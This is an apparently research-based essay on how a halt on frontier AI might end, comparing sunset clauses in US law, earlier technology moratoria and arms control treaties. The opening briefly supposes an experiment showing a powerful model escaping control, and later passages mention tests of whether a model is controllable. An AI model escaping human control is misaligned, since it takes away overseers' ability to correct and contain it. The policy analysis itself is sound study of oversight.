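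An end date mainly attracts governments that doubt the danger, and they are the ones most likely to let the halt expire. A government that already believed a lapse could be catastrophic would need little persuading to accept an open-ended halt. Agreeing to an end date works for supporters of a halt if something changes the doubters' minds before that date, such as an experiment that shows how a powerful model escapes control. If the evidence is still unclear by then, the doubters can let the halt expire, as they had in mind when they signed.

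## What happened when sunset clauses in ordinary law came due?

Many legislatures have had to decide whether to renew temporary laws, though none has yet faced that choice about an AI halt. They have let some laws lapse, repeatedly renewed others, and made some permanent. In several well-known American cases, the outcome seems to have depended more on how leaders arranged the vote than on whether the law had worked.

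### Two laws that lapsed

In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture of many semi-automatic rifles, and of magazines holding more than ten rounds, for civilian use. People could keep the ones they already owned. The ban would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. By 2004 most Americans told pollsters they wanted it to continue, and President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, though he did little to get one.

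That March, senators voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension of the ban to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The National Rifle Association, which had wanted the bill, then asked senators to reject it, and they did, 90 to 8. House leaders never held a vote on the extension, and the ban expired on 13 September. A year later Congress passed the protection for gun makers without the ban. A Senate majority supported renewal and the president was willing to sign it, but the leaders of one chamber could end the ban by not holding a vote.

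Congress had ordered a study of the ban's effects, which the criminologist Christopher Koper and two colleagues updated in 2004. They found that criminals had used assault weapons in about 2 per cent of gun crimes before the ban, and no estimate exceeded 8 per cent. They thought renewing the ban would probably have a small effect, perhaps too small to measure. But they also thought it was too early for a firm verdict, even as the ban's ten-year term was ending, because Americans still owned so many of the older large magazines.

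Manufacturers went back to making the banned guns, and Americans have since bought millions of them. Each sale gave another owner a reason to oppose a new ban. The Senate rejected one by 60 to 40 in 2013. The House passed one by 217 to 213 in 2022, but the Senate never voted on it. A lapsed AI halt could become hard to restore for the same reason. Within a year, millions of people might be using a model that the halt would have prevented.

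The surveillance powers that expired in March 2020 had much stronger support in Congress. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let investigators obtain many kinds of business records. A second power let them follow a suspect who kept changing phones, and a third, from a 2004 law, covered suspected foreign terrorists with no known link to a group. The powers had lapsed once before, on 1 June 2015, and Congress had restored them a day later. In November 2019, Congress extended them for three months as part of a bill to keep the government open.

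When the extension ran out, the powers needed a renewal bill of their own. The House passed one with modest reforms by 278 votes to 136. Senators wanted time to debate stronger privacy protections, so they approved a 77-day extension, which the House never took up. In May the Senate passed its own version by 80 votes to 16, but President Trump threatened to veto it and House leaders cancelled the final vote. The powers lapsed, even though both chambers had voted for renewal by at least two to one, because the chambers and the president never agreed on one text.

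This time a review did matter. A federal privacy board reported in February 2020 that a programme to collect Americans' phone records under Section 215 had cost about $100 million over four years and produced one significant investigation. The National Security Agency had already shut the programme down, and the House bill would have ended the authority for it. But Congress let the other powers lapse too, though few members had argued for ending them altogether. Investigators could keep using the old powers for cases that had begun before the deadline, but for new cases they had to rely on a narrower business records law, which covers companies such as hotels and car-hire firms.

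### Section 702: repeated renewal, then a lapse

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also pick up messages those foreigners exchange with Americans, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. Congress passed the section in 2008 with an end date and has set a new one at every renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

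Members of both parties used the renewals to change the programme. In the renewal before last, Congress required rules for searching the data. In 2024 it ordered annual training for FBI staff who run searches, required extra checks on searches about politicians and journalists, and banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. It also expanded the programme that year by requiring more kinds of company to help and adding drug trafficking to what agencies may investigate. A forced vote can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. Supporters of an AI halt could use such a vote to lower an outdated limit on training runs.

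The 2024 renewal was due to expire on 20 April 2026. The president, the intelligence agencies and the military wanted another renewal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said losing the programme would "significantly impair U.S. security", in a statement quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*. Opponents in both parties wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages.

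In mid-April the House rejected a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one, so Congress extended the section only to the end of the month, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to pass a three-year renewal with tougher penalties for misuse, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The next day Congress instead extended the section for another 45 days, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

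By early June members seemed to be moving towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had long supported the programme refused to renew it while Pulte was the pick, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). A procedural vote failed in the Senate on 5 June when seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) instead blames Trump's attempt to tie renewal to a voting bill he could not pass,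 which, like the Pulte dispute, was separate from the programme itself.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, for the first time since 2008, but the agencies kept collecting. A secret court approves the programme for a year at a time, and the law keeps existing approvals in force after the section expires. The court last approved it in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to hand over messages risk a fine of $250,000 a day.

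Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said nobody had tested this arrangement in court. But in a fairly close precedent from 2008, the same court ruled that orders issued under an expired predecessor of Section 702 remained in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Once the current approval runs out, the government will generally need a separate court order for each of its hundreds of thousands of targets.

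An AI halt could include a similar clause. Suppose a regulator enforced the halt through yearly orders to each company, and the law let existing orders run their full term. If the law expired on 31 December 2028, a company given its order in October would stay bound until October 2029. Supporters would have several more months to win a vote they had lost, without any company starting a large training run in the meantime. The clause would not help if the halt were a general ban without individual orders.

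The fight over Section 702 also shows that a law's supporters can try to choose which Congress votes on its renewal. The Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and many of the new members want stronger privacy rules. Himes wants to renew the section before they arrive, because he expects next year's Congress to pass a very different version (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Mike Rounds has suggested adding the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

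Senator Ron Wyden, who has fought for a warrant rule for years, opposes this plan and said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). A coalition of 27 groups also asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). By late November, nobody knew which side would win.

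### A temporary ban that became permanent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 was a three-year moratorium. It barred states from introducing taxes on internet access or taxes that treated online trade worse than other trade. Thirteen states that already taxed access could continue. Congress set up a commission to study the subject, but in 2000 its members failed to reach the two-thirds majority needed to make formal recommendations.

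Congress kept renewing the moratorium anyway. It let the ban lapse in November 2003, restored it 13 months later, and backdated the renewal to cover the gap. In 2014 and 2015 it passed five short extensions. One in 2015 lasted 11 days, and at least four of the five were part of bills to fund the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2015). Members who wanted the moratorium to end would have had to vote against those funding bills.

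Internet companies wanted the ban, and so did most of their customers, who would have seen any new tax on their monthly bills. State governments would lose the revenue. NCSL, the national association of state legislatures, published a presentation warning that internet providers might use the law to challenge other state taxes if the older taxes lost their protection. Some senators held up a permanent ban for years because they wanted Congress to first let states collect more sales tax from online shops.

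In February 2016 Congress made the ban permanent as part of a customs and trade enforcement bill, which the Senate passed by 75 votes to 20. Congress only had to delete the moratorium's start and end dates, as the text quoted in Taxgirl's *Congress Makes Internet Access Tax Ban Permanent* (2016) shows. By then only seven states still had protected taxes, which they could keep until June 2020.

A three-year pause had therefore become permanent after 17 years. Barnett feared that an AI pause would do the same, and this case shows that it can happen without anyone deciding at the start that the measure should last. But rich companies and most of the public supported the moratorium, and almost nobody outside state governments lost money from it. The richest companies would oppose an AI halt.

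### Do end dates produce real reviews?

Defenders of sunset clauses usually argue that a forced vote makes legislators answer for a law and examine its effects. American states have tested this more thoroughly than Congress has. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and by 2014 only three states had never had one. Under a typical law, the legislature must renew a licensing board or agency every four to twelve years, or it closes. Before the deadline, auditors or legislative staff interview the board's members, examine its accounts and complaints, and recommend whether to keep it. A review can take several thousand hours of work.

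*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collected the results of 505 recent reviews of boards or laws in eleven states. Legislatures eliminated 104 and renewed 401.

| State | Reviews | Eliminated | Share eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware together | 48 | 0 | 0% |
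| Four other states | 57 | 8 | 14% |
| All eleven | 505 | 104 | 21% |

Ohio reviews many small committees that few people would miss. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11 per cent. But many renewals came with changes. In a small and unscientific sample of 15 reports, Baugus and Bose found seven renewals with significant changes and five without. Maryland closed its independent board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, and gave the work to a committee under the nursing board. Such reviews rarely end laws, but they probably help legislators fix them.

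It is unclear whether sunset laws reduce spending. Texas's sunset reviews saved an estimated $784 million over 27 years and cost about $29 million, but a comparison of states found no significant difference in spending between those with sunset laws and those without. Both results could be true if wasteful states were more likely to adopt sunset laws.

The more often a law must be renewed, the less likely it is to survive. An AI halt that had to last 20 years, with renewal due every four, would need four renewals. If the risk of losing each one were 11 per cent, as for boards outside Ohio, the halt would have about a 63 per cent chance of surviving all four (0.89⁴). At Ohio's 29 per cent, the chance would be about 25 per cent. Both estimates are probably too high, because an AI halt would face far more determined opponents than a board of electrologists does.

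Congress, unlike the states, often sets an end date without requiring a review. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that legislators learn little from such deadlines. Congress makes its own procedural rules and ignores them when the political pressure is strong enough, so members can extend a law without studying it. They may also face too many deadlines to study each law. In the early 1990s, fewer than two dozen federal tax provisions were due to expire. A congressional list from 2010 had 251, including 69 that expired that year.

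Kysar also argues that temporary laws do harm. Interest groups have to lobby and donate before every deadline, which gives legislators a reason to keep setting deadlines. Businesses and government agencies can't plan, because they don't know which rules will apply next year. The legislators who choose the end date can also impose their own preferences on later legislators. She therefore recommends that laws normally have no end date.

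The cases in Congress partly support her first complaint. The final votes on Section 702 depended on an appointment, and Congress can have learned little during the 11-day extension of the tax moratorium. But over 18 years, the record on Section 702 is better than she would predict, because the deadlines led Congress to put real limits on the FBI. Wyden could win a warrant rule because the agencies need his colleagues' votes, whereas they could have ignored him if the law were permanent.

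Much of Kysar's evidence also comes from taxes, where an end date makes a tax cut look cheaper in official estimates. Drafters of an AI halt would not have that reason to set one. Kysar accepts that the case against temporary laws is weaker for emergencies and experiments, and Gersen, whom she is answering, would prefer temporary laws for newly recognised risks. An AI halt is arguably both an emergency measure and an experiment, so Kysar's warnings about lobbying and planning are more useful to a drafter than her general rule.

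### Why some temporary laws keep going

Eyal-Cohen thinks path dependence, in which each decision makes it harder to choose differently next time, explains what happens to temporary laws better than the theory that legislators keep them temporary mainly to attract donations. Under that theory, legislators would gain most by renewing the laws indefinitely, for a short period each time. She points out that many temporary laws instead expire or become permanent, and both outcomes end the donations.

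The subsidy in her study is the federal tax credit for business research, which Congress created in 1981. Companies planned around it, and their trade associations lobbied to keep it. Non-profit organisations and federal agencies also helped sustain it. Over more than three decades, Congress let the credit lapse several times but usually restored it retroactively, and finally made it permanent. Each renewal strengthened the expectation of another, so legislators who wanted to end the credit had to take it away from people who had come to rely on it.

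Those lapses did fairly little harm because Congress could renew the laws retroactively. A company that did research during a gap could claim its credit later, and Congress could cancel any internet access tax that a state had imposed in 2004. Congress could also extend an AI halt retroactively and order a company to delete any model it had trained during the gap, but by then thieves might have copied the model or the company might have published it.

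### Who would fight to renew an AI halt?

Temporary laws seem more likely to survive when the people who benefit from them are organised. Internet companies and research-intensive firms had a lot of money at stake and kept asking for renewal. The gun ban spread its benefits thinly across the public and burdened an industry and a well-organised group of owners. An AI pause would distribute its benefits and burdens in much the same way as the gun ban.

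A halt might create some organised supporters. The AI department that Sanders and Casar propose would have staff whose jobs depended on regulation, and outside evaluators would earn money from testing models. Unions and artists might want to delay automation. The company in the lead when the halt began might quietly prefer it to competition. Groups like these could produce the inertia Eyal-Cohen describes, but they would need several years to grow, and a two-year halt might end first.

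National security officials could matter more than any of them. They were the main supporters of Section 702, and their warnings helped win repeated renewals. If they came to see frontier AI as a threat to the country, they would support a halt, and few legislators like to defy them. But if they wanted stronger AI for their own use, they would probably lead the campaign against renewal. Even their support would not guarantee renewal, as the lapse in June showed.

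Supporters could also try to attach the renewal to a bill that Congress has to pass. Congress extended the Patriot Act powers in a spending bill in 2019, but they lapsed four months later when their renewal was in a separate bill. Congress also used must-pass bills to extend the internet tax moratorium through 2015. Supporters of the gun ban, however, attached it to a bill that its opponents were willing to see fail. If an AI halt expired each December, Congress could renew it in the annual defence bill by changing only the date. Renewal still wouldn't be guaranteed, because Congress passed both short extensions of Section 702 in April as separate bills, and congressional leaders decide what goes into a large bill. AI companies would lobby those leaders too.

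Attaching a halt to the defence bill would also remove the main democratic argument for an end date, because members would approve another year of the halt along with soldiers' pay and new ships, probably with little debate about whether AI was still dangerous. The privacy groups object to renewing Section 702 this way for the same reason. A separate vote would be fairer to people who think the halt should end, but one hostile chamber could then end it, perhaps in a quarrel over an appointment.

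## How have earlier halts on a technology ended?

Scientists, companies and governments have halted technologies, sometimes until a set date and sometimes until conditions were met. This section compares six of these halts in three pairs, with one of each kind in every pair. Two of the pairs each cover a single technology, and the third consists of two very long bans.

All three halts with an end date lasted well beyond it. Of the three conditions, the US government was more than two years late in meeting one, Congress has never met the second, and several states dropped the third while it was still unmet.

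| Halt | Planned end | What happened | Was the purpose met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu transmission research, 2012 | After 60 days | Ended after 369 days | In some countries, but not yet in the US |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 | When the government adopted a new policy, ideally within a year | Ended after 38 months for the main funding department | The policy existed, but the dispute continued |
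| Amazon's facial recognition for police, 2020 | After one year | Amazon extended it indefinitely | No, Congress passed no law |
| Microsoft's facial recognition for police, 2020 | When a national law was in place | Microsoft still refuses | No, Congress passed no law |
| Genetically modified crops in Switzerland, 2005 | After five years | Parliament extended it five times, most recently to the end of 2030 | Partly: researchers reported in 2012, but rules for the crops remain in dispute |
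| New nuclear plants in some US states, from 1976 | When there was a way to dispose of the waste | California kept its ban, but several states repealed theirs | No, there is still no permanent repository |

### Research on dangerous viruses

In 2011 two research teams reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads between people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. A US advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, asked two journals to leave some details out of the papers. It changed its mind in March 2012, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025).

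On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). They wrote that organisations and governments needed "time to find the best solutions", and proposed an international forum to discuss the issues, as quoted in Lab Manager's *Scientists voluntarily pause controversial research*.

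The 60-day pause was due to end on 20 March, but the researchers extended it so that authorities could review safety and security in the laboratories, which made its end depend on a condition rather than a date. In October three leading researchers argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) that scientists whose governments and institutions had approved their work should resume it.

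The whole group of scientists declared an end to their moratorium on modified H5N1 bird flu research on 23 January 2013, after just over a year. They wrote that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others", according to *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. They said they would resume work only in countries with clear rules, which the United States, the largest funder of flu research, did not yet have (Brown 2013, *Controversial Bird Flu Research To Resume*). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had discussed draft rules with researchers in December and issued the final version on 21 February.

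The pause therefore achieved much of its purpose. Under the new American rules, a project had to meet seven criteria to get funding. For instance, the altered virus had to be one that could arise naturally, and there had to be no safer way to answer the same question. Collins and Fauci, who ran the NIH and its infectious disease institute, praised the researchers for a pause that had allowed "thoughtful consideration". But the scientists who announced that the aims had been met, or nearly met, were the same ones who wanted to restart. Companies that paused AI training voluntarily would be in the same position, with far more money at stake.

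The second halt on virus research began after a run of accidents. In 2014 American government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It was to last "until a robust and broad deliberative process is completed" and the government had adopted a new policy as a result.

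The biosecurity board was to draft recommendations, and the National Research Council, which organises scientific advice for the government, was to hold a conference to discuss them. Officials allowed six months for this and three more for writing the policy, aiming to finish in less than a year. An agency head could exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. In a list of frequently asked questions the next month, the U.S. Government (2014) said that the NIH had so far identified 18 projects that might be affected.

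The advisory stage took 19 months instead of six. An outside contractor's analysis of risks and benefits took up part of that time, arriving in April 2016, a month before the board's recommendations. Adopting a policy then took another 19 months instead of three. The White House published guidance on 9 January 2017, but each department had to set up its own system for reviewing projects before it could resume funding. The Department of Health and Human Services did so on 19 December, and the NIH lifted its pause the same day in *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

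Under the 2014 announcement, the pause was to end once there was a federal policy. The White House then required departmental reviews as well, which added almost a year to a pause that was already overdue to end. Epstein notes that no other department set up a review system, so the pause stayed in force for all of them. An AI pause that ends when conditions are met could similarly end for companies under one regulator and continue for those under another.

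The pause on gain-of-function research could end once officials adopted a new policy, and they did not have to show that the research was safe. After they adopted one, CIDRAP reported in *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that scientists and other experts still saw important open questions, such as how researchers should publish their results responsibly. Over the next seven years the department reviewed only four proposals. It approved two with changes, funded the less dangerous parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the category or the reviewers were missing most of the research.

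The US government stopped the research again in May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function projects and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. They published it in July 2026, about ten months late. Under the policy, the government will no longer fund such research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Agencies were due to apply the policy from mid-November.

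Forty projects suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, will stay suspended, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said in the article that the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research could prove either too loose or too strict. A pause on this research while officials wrote new rules led to a ban on funding. Companies that accept an AI halt until new rules are written could face the same outcome.

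Sanders and Casar's proposal is the AI proposal closest to the 2014 pause. It would end when a new federal department was ready to regulate. Under the 2014 pause, the government took 38 months to finish rules for a field in which it had first identified 18 projects, so drafters should probably allow a new AI department three years to get ready rather than one.

### Police use of facial recognition

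In June 2020, during nationwide protests against police violence, three technology companies restricted what they would sell to police. IBM was first, and Amazon followed on 10 June with a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition system, Rekognition. Amazon wrote in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules".

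Microsoft set a condition for ending its halt. Its president, Brad Smith, said on 11 June 2020 that it would not sell facial recognition technology to American police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights", as quoted in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020). Smith also said that Microsoft was not supplying any American police department at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020), so the halt affected only possible future sales.

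Both companies wanted Congress to act, but it did not. Amazon's moratorium on police use of Rekognition was due to end in June 2021, but on 18 May the company extended it indefinitely. The ACLU of Washington (2021), a civil liberties group, welcomed the decision, and a colleague at the national ACLU said that the threats from police use were "identical" to those of the year before.

After Amazon's extension, both halts would last until the companies changed their minds. The main difference was that Microsoft had named the event that would end its halt, while Amazon had replaced its end date with "indefinitely" and given no condition. Police departments and campaigners could no longer tell what would end Amazon's halt. The drafter of a dated AI halt could avoid this by deciding in advance what an extension must contain.

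Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has announced an end to its halt on police use of facial recognition. Microsoft's terms of service bar state and local police in the United States from using its facial recognition service. The scope of Amazon's halt is less clear. In 2020 Amazon announced a moratorium on "police use" of its facial recognition technology, but by 2022 it was telling shareholders that the moratorium covered only one feature, face comparison, when police departments used it in criminal investigations.

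The narrower description mattered when the US Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition. An Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly that it was false to suggest the company had relaxed the moratorium, and that nothing in the disclosure showed the FBI was violating it. Rekognition also has many features that do not analyse faces. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*, a former employee has claimed in a British lawsuit that Amazon broke its promise by selling the face service to police in the UK. In June 2024 Amazon executives maintained that the company had kept its word.

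A halt can weaken without ending. If an AI company promised not to train "more powerful" models, it could keep the promise for years while gradually changing what it counted as more powerful. Outsiders would find this harder to notice than a missed deadline.

Congress still has not passed the federal law that Amazon and Microsoft were waiting for. In September 2026, members of Congress revived a bill that would bar federal agencies from using biometric surveillance, including facial recognition, without explicit permission from Congress (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). The two halts kept Amazon and Microsoft largely out of a controversial market, but police have continued to buy facial recognition from other companies, such as Clearview AI.

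The two companies' promises are weak evidence about whether an AI company would keep a similar one. Sales to police were a tiny part of either company's business, so waiting for Congress cost them little. A company that stopped developing frontier AI until Congress passed a law would be giving up its main product.

### Modified crops in Switzerland

On 27 November 2005, 55.7 per cent of Swiss voters and a majority in every canton approved a constitutional amendment requiring Swiss farming to stay free of genetic engineering for five years. The government and parliament had advised against it. Farmers could not grow genetically modified crops, but scientists could still run field trials.

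The campaigners wanted to protect farmers who sold unmodified food, and argued that a pause would allow time for research. The government set up a national research programme on the benefits and risks of the crops. The programme wasn't going to finish before the moratorium expired in November 2010, so parliament passed an ordinary law extending the halt to November 2013.

The programme reported in 2012 that its researchers had found no harm to health or the environment from the modified plants themselves, though they expected the crops available at the time to bring Swiss farmers only modest economic benefits. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, first to the end of 2017 and later to the end of 2021, 2025 and 2030, so a halt originally set for five years is now due to last 25.

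Neither the constitution nor the law required the halt to end if the researchers found the crops safe. The programme had a clear task and completed it, but legislators could still give other reasons for continuing the halt. Many Swiss consumers distrusted modified food, and farmers could advertise their produce as free of it. A government that halts AI for five years to fund safety research could easily have the same experience. If the researchers' findings are meant to end the halt, the drafters need to specify which ones.

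The five extensions were also a fairly modest choice, because Switzerland's gene technology law would still require a licence to grow a modified crop if the moratorium ended. Parliament was choosing between a ban and case-by-case approval. A legislature deciding whether to renew an AI halt might have no such licensing system, which would give it a stronger reason to renew.

The moratorium may end in stages. In 2024 Chandrasekhar and Hunt, in *CRISPR*, reported that the moratorium could exempt gene editing, which usually changes a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. Opponents of GMOs have tried to tighten the law with a new popular initiative. In June 2026 they said that at least 5,000 of their signatures had gone missing in an official recount, according to Swissinfo's *Initiative against GMOs files complaint over 'missing signatures'* (2026).

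### New nuclear plants in American states

California's legislature restricted new nuclear power plants in 1976. Under the main condition, the state's energy commission may not approve one until it finds that the federal government has approved a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". The commission must then report the finding to the legislature, and it may start approving plants if neither chamber votes to reject the finding within 100 legislative days.

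This is an unusually complete exit condition. The legislators named the evidence, the body that judges it and the way to overrule that body. They also specified that the ban stays in place until the commission makes its finding, and then ends unless the commission is overruled. The law exempted plants that were already under way, including Diablo Canyon, which still produces electricity.

In 1978 the commission concluded that nobody had met the condition. Four years later Congress required the US Department of Energy to dispose of the waste and to start collecting it by 31 January 1998. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. Nevada fought the plan for decades, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. Power companies still store spent fuel at their plants, and the federal government has paid them billions of dollars in damages for failing to take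 it.

Other states passed similar laws, and several have since removed them.

| State | Year of the ban | What changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 1983 | Repealed in 2016 |
| Kentucky | 1984 | Legislators accepted a plan for storing the waste in 2017 |
| West Virginia | 1996 | Repealed in 2022 |
| Illinois | 1987 | Legislators allowed small reactors in 2023 and large ones in 2026 |

None of these states had gained access to a permanent repository. Legislators mostly changed their minds because they wanted the electricity, the jobs or a source of power with low carbon emissions. In Illinois, growing demand from data centres was part of the argument. The bans had little effect during the decades when American utilities ordered almost no reactors, and pressure to lift them grew when companies wanted to build again.

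That timing should worry supporters of a condition-based AI halt. A halt on frontier AI would probably become more expensive each year, as chips improved and the gains from a stronger model grew. Legislators might then repeal the halt because of its cost, even if researchers were no closer to making AI safe.

Kentucky's legislators kept their law but replaced its hard condition, permanent disposal, with an easier one, a plan for storage. A reasonable argument for the change was that utilities had stored spent fuel for decades without a major accident. But legislators could do the same to an AI halt by replacing "evaluators have shown that the model is controllable" with "the company has a plan for controlling it".

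### Why the end dates slipped and the conditions stalled

All three end dates came before the work was done. Sixty days was not enough for governments to write laboratory rules, a year was not enough for Congress to regulate facial recognition, and the Swiss research programme took longer than the first five-year term. Like the organisers of the 2023 letter, the people who chose these dates may have cared more about getting started than about predicting when they would finish.

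A short term probably made the virologists' pause easier to join. The 39 competing researchers seem unlikely to have agreed to a year at the outset, though nobody asked them to. Opponents of an AI halt could reasonably cite all three cases to support Barnett's fear that a temporary pause would drag on.

But the halts continued because the people who could extend them wanted to, or did not much mind. Amazon could extend its halt without anyone's permission. The virologists had to persuade only one another, while governments and the public watched closely. The Swiss parliament had the support of most consumers and farmers. Because few people were both able and willing to object, the end dates made little difference. The American ban on assault weapons lapsed because its opponents could block a vote to renew it, and an AI halt would probably have such opponents too.

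The three conditions differed in who could meet them. The US government imposed the 2014 pause and could also write the policy that ended it, and the researchers whose funding it had frozen had strong reason to press for a decision. Microsoft was waiting for Congress, and California was waiting for the federal government to find somewhere to put nuclear waste. Neither could meet its condition itself, and the officials who could had more pressing concerns than lifting one company's or one state's ban.

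The two halts that ended at least partly because of progress on their task were both on virus research. In each case, people were working on specific rules and an organisation had the authority to issue them. Having a specific task and the authority to complete it seems to help, but it is not enough. The Department of Energy had both, as well as a deadline, but failed to open a nuclear waste repository because Nevada and later the White House opposed the site.

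By this standard, a regulator's readiness or a set of tests for one model would be a more promising exit condition for AI than the broad scientific consensus and strong public support in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. No organisation is responsible for producing a consensus, and none could produce one by working harder. Supporters of the statement may accept this, since many of them would rather wait too long than build superintelligence too early, but it is a serious weakness for anyone who wants the halt to end at the right time.

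### How much six cases can prove

These halts are well known and fit into pairs, and they are not a random sample. Even if they were, three extensions out of three would prove little about how often dated halts are extended. If only 37 per cent of all dated halts outlasted their end dates, three in a row would still do so about 5 per cent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

A different selection of cases could change the pattern. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms until they understood the hazards better. The group also called for an international meeting early the next year. At that meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, the scientists agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. This condition-based halt lasted about seven months and ended roughly when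 its organisers had hoped. The whaling moratorium and Britain's halt on fracking would also complicate the comparison.

The six halts also differed widely in legal force. Amazon and Microsoft made promises about their own sales, and the virologists about their own experiments. The 2014 pause affected only federally funded research. The Swiss and American state laws bound everyone in their territory, but farmers could still grow modified crops in other countries and utilities could build reactors in other states. None of these halts had to hold back the most valuable work of several rival companies and two rival powers at once.

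## What happened when arms control limits reached their end dates?

Arms control agreements resemble an AI halt more closely than gun or tax laws do, because they restrain rival governments that each fear the other will get ahead. Three treaties in the table between Washington and Moscow expired, and none of the expirations set off an immediate build-up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and an American halt to nuclear tests lasted decades beyond their first terms. Arms races followed the end of the 1958 test moratorium and the 1922 naval treaty. The Iran nuclear deal broke down before most of its end dates.

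| Agreement | Duration clause | How it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until the end of 1936, then until two years after any member gave notice | Japan gave notice in 1934 | A race to build battleships |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | One year at first, with informal extensions | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 | A record number of tests in 1962, then a partial ban in 1963 |
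| NPT, 1970 | A conference after 25 years to choose how long to extend it | Members made it permanent in 1995 | Still in force |
| Interim Agreement on missiles (SALT I), 1972 | Five years | Expired in 1977 | Both sides said they would keep to its limits |
| American test halt, 1992 | Nine months, then a few tests, then a ban unless another country tested | Presidents kept extending the halt | More than three decades without an American test |
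| START I, 1994 | 15 years, with possible five-year extensions | Expired in December 2009 | 14 months without a treaty, then New START |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | No end date, but it begins only when 44 named states have ratified it | It has never begun | Almost every country has stopped testing anyway |
| New START, 2011 | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | Expired in February 2026 | No successor |
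| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Limits that ended after 5 to 25 years | The US left in 2018, and UN sanctions returned in 2025 | War, and no new agreement |

### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Article XIV set the treaty to last ten years and allowed the two governments to extend it by up to five more (text in "The World and Japan" Database, 2010). They could extend it only once, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*.

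New START nearly lapsed when its first term ended on 5 February 2021. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says President Trump's first administration held few constructive talks with Russia for three years. In late 2020 it offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused. Joe Biden took office with 16 days left and agreed to the full five years. The two governments completed the extension on 3 February, two days before the deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Biden did not need another Senate vote because senators had approved the option along with the treaty in 2010. If the term had ended a month earlier, before Biden took office, the treaty would probably have lapsed.

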